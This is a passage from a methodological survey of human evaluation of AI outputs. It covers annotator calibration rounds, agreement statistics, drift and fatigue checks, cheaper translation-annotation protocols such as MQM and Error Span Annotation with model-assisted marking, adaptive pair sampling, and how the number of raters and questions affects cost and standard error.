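Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *EvalAlign*, needed many more rounds. Their annotators answered detailed questions about generated images, such as whether a body was distorted or an object had the right color. After written guidelines and a training session, the annotators completed nine trial rounds on 50 images. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa after each round and explained the guidelines again. Kappa was 0.681 in the last round, but the paper doesn't report the first eight values, so readers can't tell how agreement changed. The annotators also seem to have judged the same 50 images each time, so by the end they would have remembered many of the expected answers.

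The 20 annotators for *RoboJudge* did four rounds of 100 practice videos each, with feedback from reviewers in between. Here every round is on record:

| How two annotators compared | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average difference in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

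Most of the improvement came in the last round, so a team that stopped after three rounds would have concluded that training hardly worked. The paper gives no specific reason for the jump.

These figures are not corrected for chance, which is a problem on a five-point scale. If two annotators ignore the videos and each give a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time, they will give the same score 37.5% of the time and be within one point 87.5% of the time. So part of the rise could come from annotators learning to avoid extreme scores. A table of how often they used each score in each round would show whether they did.

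In the main evaluation for *RoboJudge*, a second annotator reviewed the first one's scores and comments, and an expert made the final decision. This may catch mistakes, but because the second annotator saw the first one's scores, it can't show whether the agreement reached in the fourth round lasted.

The voice-assistant study described earlier, *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, included one meeting about five conversations, followed directly by the main batch. Agreement was poor, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight dimensions. The paper attributes this to scores clustering at the top of the scale, which is a fair explanation for some dimensions. For accent handling, for example, the average score was 4.88, and all three raters were within one point of each other 88.5% of the time.

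It doesn't explain the raters' other disagreements. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 and another 4.85 for the same recordings, and the three raters were within one point of each other only about half the time. On the sound quality of interruptions, they were within one point for only 17.7% of recordings. A calibration meeting should remove full-point differences in strictness.

A second trial round of five more conversations would have taken three raters less than two hours in total, compared with about 73 hours for the main batch, based on the paper's estimate that a rater needs six to eight minutes per conversation. The paper concludes that two of the eight dimensions need better definitions. The team might have learned this from a second trial, before the raters had scored 209 recordings.

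For *ShiJianBench*, two annotators labeled a pilot set without seeing each other's answers. The team reviewed their disagreements, refined the guidelines and repeated the process until agreement was stable. After the main labeling, two people who had not helped develop the guidelines labeled 10% of the data as a check.

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave each annotator individual feedback. Candidates judged five practice answers from search engines, and the researchers reviewed each person's work and corrected misunderstandings. Individual feedback takes more of the researchers' time than a group meeting, but it keeps annotators from adopting the view of the most confident person in the group.

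The next table compares the five projects that trained a fixed panel. The projects used different measures of agreement, so their agreement figures are not comparable.

| Project | Trial sample | Rounds | Stopping rule | Agreement | Pay disclosed with the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues | 5 messages with 25 replies per round | 2 | None stated | 78.8% match with experts, round 2 | $10,528 for all human work |
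| Tan and colleagues | 50 images | 9 | None stated | Kappa 0.681, last round | None |
| *RoboJudge* | 100 videos per round | 4 | None stated | 52.9% same score, last round | None |
| Voice-assistant study | 5 conversations | 1 | One meeting | Alpha −0.15 to 0.08, main batch | None |
| *ShiJianBench* | Not stated | Not stated | "Stable agreement" | Weighted kappa 0.71 to 0.98, before adjudication | None |

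### Deciding when to stop

A team that measures agreement on small samples can easily stop training after a lucky round. Suppose Ana and Ben truly agree on 75% of chatbot answers and never improve. They rate 20 new answers each round and stop once they match on at least 17 (85%). Their chance of passing is 23% in any one round, 64% within four rounds and 90% within nine. The team would then report at least 85% agreement, but agreement in the main evaluation would fall back to 75%.

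*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* avoided this problem by fixing the number of meetings in advance. A team could instead have its annotators judge one more fresh batch after it decides to stop, and report only the result from that batch.

Some projects instead test each annotator against reference labels, which is more informative than measuring agreement among trainees, who may all share a mistake. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark on everyday value dilemmas, ends its training with an exam of 50 items and a pass mark of 0.75 for Cohen's kappa. But candidates had already needed a kappa above 0.75 on 50 items to be selected for the training, so passing the exam could confirm that they were still good enough, but not that they had learned anything.

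Fifty items also give only a rough estimate of kappa. On a yes-or-no task where both labels are equally common, an annotator who gets 44 of 50 right has a kappa of 0.76 and passes. The 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.89, so the annotator's true kappa could be well below the passing mark.

For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the researchers gave several annotation teams a pilot test and hired the most accurate team in each subject area. The chosen teams were right more than 90% of the time in the pilot. They probably did a little worse in the main work, because the best score among several candidates usually includes some good luck. However, the researchers reviewed the pilot errors with them before the main work, which may have offset the drop.

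Ariel and Laban deliberately did not grade their calibration round. Their two raters scored the same ten answers from 0 to 3 and discussed every difference of two points or more. Raters who can't fail have less reason to guess what the researchers want to hear. But if one rater were always one point stricter than the other, this rule would never trigger a discussion, although the instructions ask the raters to look for such consistent biases.

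### The standard for listening tests

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published Recommendation P.808 in 2018 and revised it in 2021. It is a standard for collecting speech quality ratings from crowd workers, who listen at home on their own equipment. In the basic test, they rate each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

The procedure has three parts. A qualification job screens candidates with questions about their hearing and language and tests of their equipment. A training job then gives them practice clips that range from very poor to very good. Without this practice, someone who starts with three mediocre clips may give the best one a 5. In the final rating job, they rate the real clips, with control items mixed in.

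The two main kinds of control item are trapping questions and gold-standard clips. In a trapping question, a recorded voice interrupts the clip and asks the listener to choose a particular score, to check whether the person is listening at all. A gold-standard clip sounds so obviously good or bad that a careful listener should score it roughly as expected.

P.808 listeners never meet for a discussion like the one between Ana, Ben and Carla, and nobody rewrites the guidelines between rounds. That is reasonable for sound quality, because most people can recognize it without a definition and a large group of listeners averages out many individual differences. It would work less well for a criterion such as "personalized advice", where annotators first have to learn what the term covers. The voice-assistant study took the general form of its five-point scale from P.808 but used three contracted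 raters and a meeting.

### Watching for drift and fatigue

A calibration round can't detect drift or fatigue, because both develop later.

Teams can check consistency by showing annotators some items twice, as *ESC-Skills* did with 5% of its conversations. If an annotator gives an answer a 2 in the first week and a 4 in the third, either their standard has changed or they were unsure all along. The team can tell which by comparing the annotator's scores across all the repeated items, since a changed standard moves most scores in the same direction, while uncertainty moves some up and others down. The check fails if annotators remember their old scores.

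In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments from Bangladesh, 14 annotators first had to reach a kappa of 0.65, and all of them did, scoring from 0.66 to 0.81. After that, 2% of the comments they labeled had known answers, which let the team compare each annotator with a fixed standard. The team paused anyone whose agreement fell below the threshold, retrained them on the relevant cases and required them to qualify again. It also reviewed the affected batches and had comments relabeled where necessary.

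When only 2% of comments have known answers, such a check reacts slowly, because an annotator sees just 20 of them in 1,000 comments. Suppose the annotator's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 75%, and the team steps in when at most 15 of the 20 answers are right. The team would catch the drop 59% of the time, and only after those 1,000 comments. It would also stop an annotator who is still at 90% about 4% of the time. More known-answer items would speed this up, but the team pays for each of them and learns nothing new about the model.

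*MultiWorldBench* (2026), a video benchmark, relies on inspection instead. Annotators practice on 30 samples and go over their mistakes with the researchers. During the main evaluation, the researchers inspect a random 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of those judgments are wrong, a different annotator redoes the whole batch. In a batch of 100, they would inspect 20 judgments and reject the batch if they found at least three errors. An annotator who is wrong a fifth of the time would fail this check in about 79% of batches, assuming the researchers recognize every error. However, an inspector who sees the annotator's answer first may accept a wrong one because it looks plausible. Checking judgments against answers that the team set in advance avoids this problem.

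Teams can also track agreement between annotators over time, as *ReportLogic* (2026) did with three annotators for every item. This shows when one annotator drifts away from the others, but not when they all drift together, for instance because they have read so many mediocre chatbot answers that an average one starts to look good. It also requires several judgments per item, so Badawi and colleagues could have used it for at most a fifth of their replies.

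None of these protocols is evidence that the checks work. To test that, a team would have to compare monitored annotators with unmonitored ones, or plant known changes and count how many the checks detect. The inspection for *EvalAlign* does suggest that later checks are still needed after careful training. After nine trial rounds, experts who spot-checked the finished work still sent back 423 samples, then another 112.

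Trapping questions have some experimental support. In 2015, Babak Naderi and colleagues compared several kinds in a crowdsourced test of speech quality and checked the ratings against laboratory ratings. The two sets matched best when a recorded voice told workers that good answers were important and then asked them to select a particular option. Such questions may therefore motivate workers as well as expose those who aren't listening. The experiment was about attention, though, and provides little evidence about whether standards shift over weeks.

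The effects of rater fatigue may be easier to prevent than to detect. In the voice-assistant study, each rater worked through the recordings in a different random order. Raters still got tired, but not all at the same recording, so fatigue was less likely to distort the comparison between recordings.

### Other explanations for a gain between rounds

If six of seven trainees match the experts more often after a workshop, several things other than the workshop could explain the improvement.

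By the second round, the trainees knew the software and the 20 parts of the scheme, so they might have improved without any discussion. Practice alone isn't always enough, since participants in the Czech experiment on machine-written text who practiced without feedback showed no measurable progress. But a 20-part scheme takes more getting used to than a choice between two passages.

Easier items would also raise everyone's score. R7 did not improve, which is slight evidence against this explanation, because easier messages should have helped R7 too. To test it, half the trainees could code set A before the workshop and set B after it, while the other half did the reverse. If B were easier, it would raise one half's scores after the workshop and the other half's before it, so the effect would largely cancel out.

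The trainees who started lowest mostly gained the most. Badawi and colleagues suggest that R5 and R6 responded to feedback. However, anyone with an unusually bad first round is likely to do better in the next, because the same bad luck is unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a team that retrains only its weakest annotators will nearly always see it.

Changing the annotators can affect agreement more than training them does. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced annotators gave the same answer for 62% of items in the second round. In the third round, a doctoral student replaced a psychology professor, and the figure fell to 39%. The two remaining annotators agreed poorly with the student, with AC1 values of 0.08 and 0.11. If the professor had replaced the student instead, the rise in agreement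 would have looked like an effect of training. Teams that drop an annotator should therefore report agreement in both rounds for the full panel and for the annotators who stayed, a comparison that Badawi and colleagues' figures allow.

If the team rewrites its guidelines between rounds, agreement may rise because the guidelines improved, not because the annotators did. That is a good outcome, because better guidelines also help annotators who join later. But agreement can also rise because the new rules are cruder. A rule like "Any answer with an apology scores at least 3" is easy to apply consistently, but it would make the rail company's scores worse.

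Deference is harder to spot. After a meeting, Carla may give the scores she expects Ana to give, because Ana has more experience or argued more forcefully. Agreement then rises even though Carla hasn't changed her mind. The risk is greater when trainees learn from the people who will later assess them, and when they are expected to match those people's labels.

Comparing the original annotators with newcomers who have only the written guidelines is a good way to test for both problems. In *ShiJianBench*, the two original annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.93 on how well an adviser had tailored its advice to the investor. The two newcomers reached 0.74, so the original pair may have shared an understanding that the guidelines didn't state. On whether a simulated investor's statements fitted the facts, the newcomers agreed more than the original pair, at 0.90 against 0.75. Deference can't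 easily explain that result, but the newcomers labeled only 30 conversations for this criterion, and a few chance agreements could account for much of the difference.

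## Experiments on reducing the cost of each judgment

Badawi and colleagues spent most of their budget on the main evaluation, and training annotators hardly reduces that cost. A team can reduce it only by asking annotators for less detail, letting a model do some of their work, or skipping judgments that probably wouldn't change the result. Most experiments on these methods are in machine translation, because marking translation errors is slow and the people who do it well are expensive.

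### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

The professional translators who re-ranked the systems from WMT 2020 marked errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors from which each team picks what it needs. In Freitag and colleagues' version, an annotator reads the translation next to its source, highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions, such as the format of dates. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't obscure the meaning. A third level, neutral, is for personal preferences and deducts no points.

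Suppose the rail company's German website says "Die Erstattung dauert zwei Monate." ("The refund takes two months."), and a system translates this as "The refund take two weeks", without the full stop.

| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two weeks" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "take" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| No full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

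The sentence gets 6.1 points, where 0 is perfect. If a second annotator marks only "two weeks", the second score is 5 and the average is 5.55. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, which here is usually a sentence. If the translation is too garbled for them to separate the errors, they mark all of it as a "non-translation", which adds 25 points, the maximum.

The choice of error weights can determine which system ranks higher. If a major error counts for 5 penalty points and a minor error for 1, a translation with one major error scores better than one with seven minor errors. It scores worse, with 10 points against 7, if a major error has the weight of 10 that the MQM standard recommends. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

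According to the MQM guidelines, annotation costs roughly $1 per segment with three annotators, though the price varies a lot. Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller projects from their own data to find out how many ratings a team needs. They aimed for a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full results, which for ten systems means about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. Reaching it took 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At 33 cents per rating, that is about $320 and $1,240 per system, respectively.

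They also found that 900 ratings gave more accurate system scores when spread over many documents, with three consecutive sentences rated from each, than when used on longer stretches of fewer documents. Rating the same sentences for every system also helps, as does having the same person rate all the versions of a sentence where possible.

### Error Span Annotation

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, dropped the error categories. Annotators still highlight errors as major or minor, with a special tag for missing content, then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. For the refund sentence, an annotator might mark "two weeks" as major and "take" as minor, then give the segment 40. The team uses only that score. The marks are mainly meant to make the annotator look for errors before scoring.

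Annotators don't have to learn a catalogue of error types, so the researchers could hire translators and bilingual speakers with no MQM experience and show them a short interactive tutorial. Two such groups, of eight and ten people, judged English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human. Ten professionals with MQM experience judged the same translations using MQM.

The median time per segment, averaged over annotators, fell from 49 seconds with MQM to 34 with Error Span Annotation, which the paper reports as a 32% reduction. When all annotators' times were pooled, the median fell from 38 seconds to 29, a 23% reduction. The MQM professionals also earned twice as much per hour, so each judgment cost 62% to 65% less with Error Span Annotation. The lower wage accounted for more of that difference than the faster work did.

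To measure consistency, the researchers compared the two Error Span Annotation groups with each other and had annotators repeat their work two months later. In the table, Kendall's correlation compares the order of the scores, and Pearson's measures how closely they follow a straight line. The last column shows how often an annotator marked at least one error in a segment where the other judgment also had one.

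| Judgments compared | Kendall | Pearson | Found an error again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, Error Span | 0.149 | 0.403 | 69.6% |
| Same annotator, MQM | 0.207 | 0.189 | 61.9% |
| Different annotators, Error Span | 0.254 | 0.482 | 66.6% |
| Different annotators, MQM | 0.116 | 0.281 | 40.1% |

The paper claims that Error Span Annotation did better on every measure, but its table shows MQM ahead on the order of scores within annotators (0.207 against 0.149). The comparison between annotators is also unfair to MQM. Both Error Span Annotation groups used the same software, whereas the paper compares its MQM group with an earlier campaign that used different software and a different order of documents, and whose annotators marked more than six times as many errors per segment. All the correlations are fairly low. By either correlation measure, people who used Error Span Annotation agreed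 more with other annotators than with their own earlier scores, which is odd enough that I would not read much into small differences.

The evidence on rankings is better. Each protocol put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the earlier MQM campaign, so the cheaper annotators ranked systems as well as the professionals did, even when MQM was the standard.

The individual marks are less reliable than the scores. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators using Error Span Annotation gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM, but they highlighted the random words only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM. A developer who switched from MQM to find out what is wrong with a system would therefore get less reliable marks as well as losing the error categories. The experiment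 covered only one language pair.

### Error marks filled in by a model

Annotators spend much of their time looking for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used GPT-4 to highlight suspected errors first. Professional translators then corrected the marks and scored the translations from 0 to 100 themselves. GPT-4 tended to mark too many errors, which suited the purpose because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error.

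The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but the time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52, or about 10%, because a segment had 1.63 marks on average instead of 0.45. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 marks gives 129 seconds, so the paper's figure of 71 must come from a different calculation.) A team that only wants scores would save the 10%, though a team that wants a detailed list of errors may care about the time per error.

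Skipping the segments in which GPT-4 finds no errors saves more. GPT-4 found none in 24% of the segments, and the annotators also found none in 88% of those. If a team gave all these segments a score of 100 without showing them to anyone, it would need almost 25% fewer judgments, and only one pair of systems would change order. The saving in hours is probably smaller, since a segment with nothing to correct should be quick to judge.

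In the remaining 12% of the skipped segments, or about 3% of all segments, the annotators had found errors that GPT-4 missed. These missed errors do little harm to a ranking if they are spread evenly over the systems, but they would be a serious problem if one system were especially prone to the kinds of errors GPT-4 tends to miss.

The assisted annotators were also more consistent. The correlation between different annotators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between annotators' scores and their own earlier ones rose from 0.222 to 0.486. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that 2,000 assisted judgments give as stable a ranking as 2,500 unassisted ones. However, the assisted annotators all started from the same GPT-4 marks, which would raise agreement even if the marks were wrong. Rankings from GPT-4's marks alone were slightly more stable than those from assisted annotators.

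### Testing for over-reliance

Annotators paid by the item have a reason to accept the model's marks without checking them. To test for this, Zouhar and colleagues planted 12 damaged translations (such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never") in every 100 segments and left the damage unmarked, so annotators who only confirmed the existing marks would miss it.

The assisted annotators highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those who worked without the model. But they scored the damaged version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for the unassisted annotators. They also seem to have noticed when the model made a mistake, since they accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after. The number of corrections stayed about the same from the beginning of the job to the end, so there was no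 sign that people gradually stopped checking.

This test is reasonable but easy. Anyone who reads the sentence will notice "Squirrels are never", but an annotator has to check the German to notice "two weeks" in place of "two months". A trusting annotator would miss subtle errors like the second one. The test also covers only errors that the model missed, not correct words that it marked as wrong.

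GPT-4 was also one of the translation systems being evaluated, and it ranked first both by its own marks and by the assisted annotators' judgments. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a bias toward systems built on the same model and suggest taking the marks from two different models. They also advise against using assisted judgments to test automatic metrics.

### Suggestions on subjective questions

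*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested model suggestions on a vaguer task. Crowd workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as a line of text, as text with a notice that it came from AI, or already highlighted in the form. The full experiment, which included a second model and a second set of conversations, involved 410 annotators.

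The suggestions did not save time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them. The assisted workers also had to say how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that suggestions slow people down, but it is evidence against their making people much faster.

GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on the labels. A majority of workers chose only 40% of the suggested themes when they worked without help, but 81% to 87% when they could see the suggestions. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, and a researcher who used the assisted labels would have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated. Workers also felt more confident, but their failure rate on simple check questions did not change significantly.

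Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels, treating those labels as correct. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels workers made without its suggestions and 0.79 against those they made with them, although GPT-4's own labels were the same both times. Some of the assisted labels may have been better, because a list of 20 themes is long and a suggestion may remind people of a theme they had overlooked. But the 0.79 is useless as a measure of GPT-4's performance, because the model had helped produce the labels it was scored against.

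A translator can reject a false mark by pointing to the source text. If a model suggests the label "empathetic" for one of the rail company's replies, Ana has much less evidence to check it against, so it is easier for her to agree. The results may also differ because the translators were professionals and the other annotators were crowd workers. Nobody has separated these two explanations here, but a team that wants its annotators' own opinions should probably not show them a model's suggestions first.

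### Correcting earlier marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct a finished set of MQM marks without telling them whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or from one of two models. The table gives the share of marks the translators left unchanged and the number they added, as a percentage of the original marks.

| Source of the marks | Unchanged, Chinese–English | Unchanged, English–German | Added, Chinese–English | Added, English–German |
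|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 81.3% | 83.4% | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Another annotator | 61.9% | 67.3% | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| Model | 48.0% | 47.5% | 173.8% | 202.1% |

Experienced annotators found about a third more errors on a second pass, even when reviewing their own work, so a single pass evidently misses many.

There is no answer key for a translation, so the researchers judged quality by whether separate annotators agreed more often. They measured how often two annotators preferred the same one of two translations or both rated them equal. For English to German, agreement rose from 57% to 66% when one annotator had corrected their own marks and the other had corrected a third person's. For Chinese to English, it rose from 53% to 57%. Nobody contributed to both sets of marks, so the gain can't come from annotators copying each other.

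This improves quality but doesn't reduce the cost, because somebody has to do a second pass. A team could spend the same money on a second independent annotation and average the two, which would still let it measure agreement. The paper doesn't compare these options.

Correcting a model's marks takes only one human pass. It was 12% faster than marking from scratch for Chinese to English, but only 2% faster for English to German. Annotators also agreed more with the marks that two other people had produced together, with matching preferences rising from 53% to 55% and from 58% to 63%. These professionals therefore did slightly better work at about the same cost.

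The small saving makes sense because the models left out many errors. The professionals, working alone, had marked 2.7 times as many. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 marked about three times as many errors as the unassisted annotators. Both experiments used translations from the 2023 competition, and one of the two models here was the same GPT-4 system, so the difference probably came from the annotators. An annotator who would have marked very few errors gets a long list to check, but an experienced MQM annotator still has to search for the errors missing from a short one.

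Riley and colleagues also tested whether annotators would accept false marks. They labeled random words that no annotator had marked before as major errors. Annotators left these false marks unchanged 12.8% of the time for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. A few annotators accounted for much of this, since the medians were only 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, but one person kept 78.8%. A team that uses prefilled marks could plant a few false ones to find such annotators early and retrain or replace them.

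### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing every pair of M models takes M(M − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt, so five models need 10, ten need 45 and twenty need 190. Doubling the number of models therefore roughly quadruples the number of judgments to pay for, whereas with separate ratings it would only double.

In the video study that tested annotator training, Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid any of their 2,000 comparisons with a predictable result.

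The method first scores each video automatically by adding up its normalized results on seven measures, such as flicker and smoothness of motion. For each pair of videos, it then computes an exponentially decaying function of the difference d between their scores, such as e^(−αd), where the constant α sets the rate of decay. The value is close to 1 when the scores are similar and close to 0 when they are very different. The method adds up these values for each prompt's ten pairs and sorts the prompts so that those with the most similar scores come first. Annotators start by judging all 200 pairs from the first 20 prompts.

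From these judgments the program estimates each model's strength. A simple win rate wouldn't do, because the models will soon have faced different opponents, and a strong model that skips its easy matches would look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues instead use a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which takes the opponent's strength into account and allows ties. If models i and j have strengths pᵢ and pⱼ, then

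P(i wins) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

P(tie) = pᵢpⱼ(θ² − 1) / ((pᵢ + θpⱼ)(θpᵢ + pⱼ))

The parameter θ describes how readily annotators call a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and higher values make them more common. If two models have strengths of 2 and 1 and θ = 1.5, the stronger model wins 57% of the time, the weaker one wins 25%, and 18% of comparisons are ties. The program finds the strengths and the θ that make the observed judgments most probable.

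The remaining pairs come in batches of 80. For each pair, the program applies the decaying function to the difference between the two models' strengths and uses the result as the probability of showing the pair to annotators. With α = 1, it would keep about 15% of pairs between models with strengths of 2.7 and 0.8, and 90% of pairs between models with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. The paper describes the function's value as the probability of discarding a pair, but that would discard the most closely matched pairs most often, and the discards the paper reports fit the opposite reading. The program re-estimates the strengths as judgments come in, and annotation stops when the ranking on all six criteria has stayed the same five times in a row.

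Each annotator judged 1,068 pairs on average, or 53% of the 2,000. On every criterion, the resulting rankings matched those from trained annotators who judged all 2,000 pairs.

Discarding pairs made the score of Gen2, the clear leader, less certain. About three quarters of the discarded pairs involved Gen2, so its confidence interval was wider than the others'. (The paper's counts can't refer to a single annotator, because they include 230 discarded pairs for Gen2 and Latte, which were compared on only 200 prompts, but the proportions are clear enough.) Gen2 still ranked first, since even the lower end of its interval was above every other model. A buyer deciding whether Gen2 is good enough to justify a higher price would need some of the discarded comparisons.

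The saving would probably be smaller without such a clear leader. If five models are nearly equal, there are few lopsided pairs to skip, and the ranking may keep changing, which delays stopping. The ranking may also stay the same for five checks by chance, just as agreement may look good by chance when a team repeats calibration rounds until it does. From simulations on sets of two to four models, Zhang and colleagues project that the number of judgments would grow almost in proportion to the number of models, but this projection extends far beyond the five models tested.

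Stopping early also changes the mix of prompts. The sorting put many prompts about food and architecture first, because the automatic measures did not clearly separate those videos, and put more of the prompts about vehicles, scenery and animals later. An evaluation that stops halfway may therefore underrate a model that is unusually good at animals. A team could guard against this by sorting prompts within each category.

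### What the WMT evaluations use now

WMT has largely moved to the cheaper protocol, Error Span Annotation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators judged 60 systems in about half of the 30 language pairs. They used this protocol for all of these pairs except English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, where they used MQM. The organizers therefore saved time, but because they still hired professionals, they may not have gotten the full saving from lower pay for less specialized annotators.

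The 2025 results are also a reason for caution about using automatic scores to filter systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human judges found it considerably worse than the top systems. Such a filter could also remove a good system before human judges saw it.

For 2026 the organizers planned to stop using automatic scores to drop weak systems. The task description for WMT26 (2026) announces "contrastive" human evaluation with a protocol based on Error Span Annotation. "Contrastive" presumably means that annotators see competing translations together. Dynamic sampling would make it affordable to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones. The description doesn't specify how the sampling works, so it may differ considerably from the method for videos.

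It also gives no prices, though it thanks partner organizations for sponsoring the human evaluation. The MQM guidelines' estimate of $1 per segment is old and doesn't transfer easily, because segments in the 2025 test were often about 100 words long rather than a single sentence. More recently, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) put the cost of its automated translation evaluator at roughly a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. None of the savings on human work described above is nearly that large.

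## Datasets with many raters per item: genuine disagreement and panel size

The rail company wants to compare its old chatbot with a new one and can afford 600 judgments. It could give 200 questions to each of three raters or 60 questions to each of ten. Which design gives the more trustworthy result depends on how much raters disagree, and on whether their disagreement reflects mistakes that training could correct or opinions worth recording.

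### The uncertainty in a comparison of two models

In each judgment, a rater scores both chatbots' answers to one question, and the team subtracts the old chatbot's score from the new one's. The average of these differences is the gap between the chatbots. If the same K raters judge all N questions, the variance of the average gap is

V(average gap) = V(items)/N + V(raters)/K + V(rest)/(N × K)

and its square root is the standard error. V(items) is how much the true gap varies from question to question, for instance because the new chatbot is much better on refunds and no better on timetables. V(raters) is how much raters differ in the gap they see overall. If Ana likes apologies and the new chatbot apologizes constantly, she sees a larger gap than Ben on nearly every question. V(rest) covers slips, moods and one person's reaction to one particular answer.

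Ordinary strictness drops out of this formula, because a rater who scores everything a point too low does so for both chatbots. Strictness would matter if the company wanted to report that the new chatbot averages 3.8. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, separates the two cases into relative and absolute error. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that relative error contains the components that change a rank order, and absolute error adds those that shift all scores up or down. The theory also supplies the divisors. For example, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) divides each component by the number of conditions it averages over.

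The table shows the formula at work with variances of 0.64 for items, 0.09 for raters and 1.0 for the rest.

| Design (600 judgments) | Items | Raters | Rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions, 1 rater | 0.0011 | 0.0900 | 0.0017 | 0.30 |
| 200 questions, 3 raters | 0.0032 | 0.0300 | 0.0017 | 0.19 |
| 60 questions, 10 raters | 0.0107 | 0.0090 | 0.0017 | 0.15 |
| 20 questions, 30 raters | 0.0320 | 0.0030 | 0.0017 | 0.19 |
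| 600 questions, a new rater for each | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 | 0.05 |

V(raters) is by far the smallest of the three variances, but with three raters it causes most of the uncertainty, because the team divides it by 3 and the others by 200 or 600. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error with three raters would still be 0.17, which is larger than with ten raters and 60 questions.

The problem is easy to miss in the analysis. Suppose the team averages the three raters' gaps for each of the 200 questions and calculates a standard error from those 200 averages. It gets about 0.07 instead of 0.19, because each rater's overall leaning is the same on every question and so adds no variation between questions. If passengers in general see no difference between the chatbots, the team would still report a significant difference at the 5% level about 46% of the time. The 0.07 is correct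 only for estimating what these same three people would think of further answers. That might be all the company wants to know if the three are its complaints officers and they apply the company's own standard.

Ten raters can get the standard error below 0.15 if they don't all judge the same questions. If each judges 60 different ones, the team covers 600 questions with the same 600 judgments, and the standard error falls to 0.11. But no question then has two judgments, so the team can't measure agreement or notice a careless rater. A sensible compromise is to give everyone a small shared set and divide up the rest.

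The standard error also determines statistical power, the probability that an evaluation detects a gap of a given size. For a 5% significance level, power is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable is below gap/SE − 1.96. If the new chatbot is truly 0.4 points better, three raters with 200 questions would detect this 57% of the time, and ten raters with 60 questions 78% of the time. Power reaches the usual target of 80% when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.52 points with three raters, 0.41 with ten, and 0.15 with a new rater for every question. The figures for three raters are too optimistic because the team has to estimate V(raters) from only three people.

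### Adding the cost of training

A new rater for every judgment would be ideal if raters needed no preparation. When they do, the cost of the evaluation is

cost = F + T × K + J × N × K

This is the earlier cost formula (T per rater trained, J per judgment), but it combines guidelines and supervision into a fixed cost F and assumes that everyone who is trained stays. If training costs $100 per rater and each judgment costs $1, the total excluding F is $900 for three raters answering 200 questions each, $1,600 for ten raters answering 60 each, and $60,600 for 600 raters answering one each.

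So training costs favor a small panel and V(raters) favors a large one. If B is the money left after fixed costs, the standard error is smallest when

N = √((B × V(items) + T × V(rest)) / (J × V(raters))) and K = B / (T + J × N)

With $1,600 and free training, the best design is about 15 raters answering 107 questions each. If training costs $100 per rater, the best design is seven or eight raters answering about 112 questions each, and the standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.14. Paying for training halves the panel but barely changes the number of questions per rater. The $100 may be low relative to the $1 paid per judgment, since onboarding one trainee in Badawi and colleagues' project cost about as much as 160 judgments.

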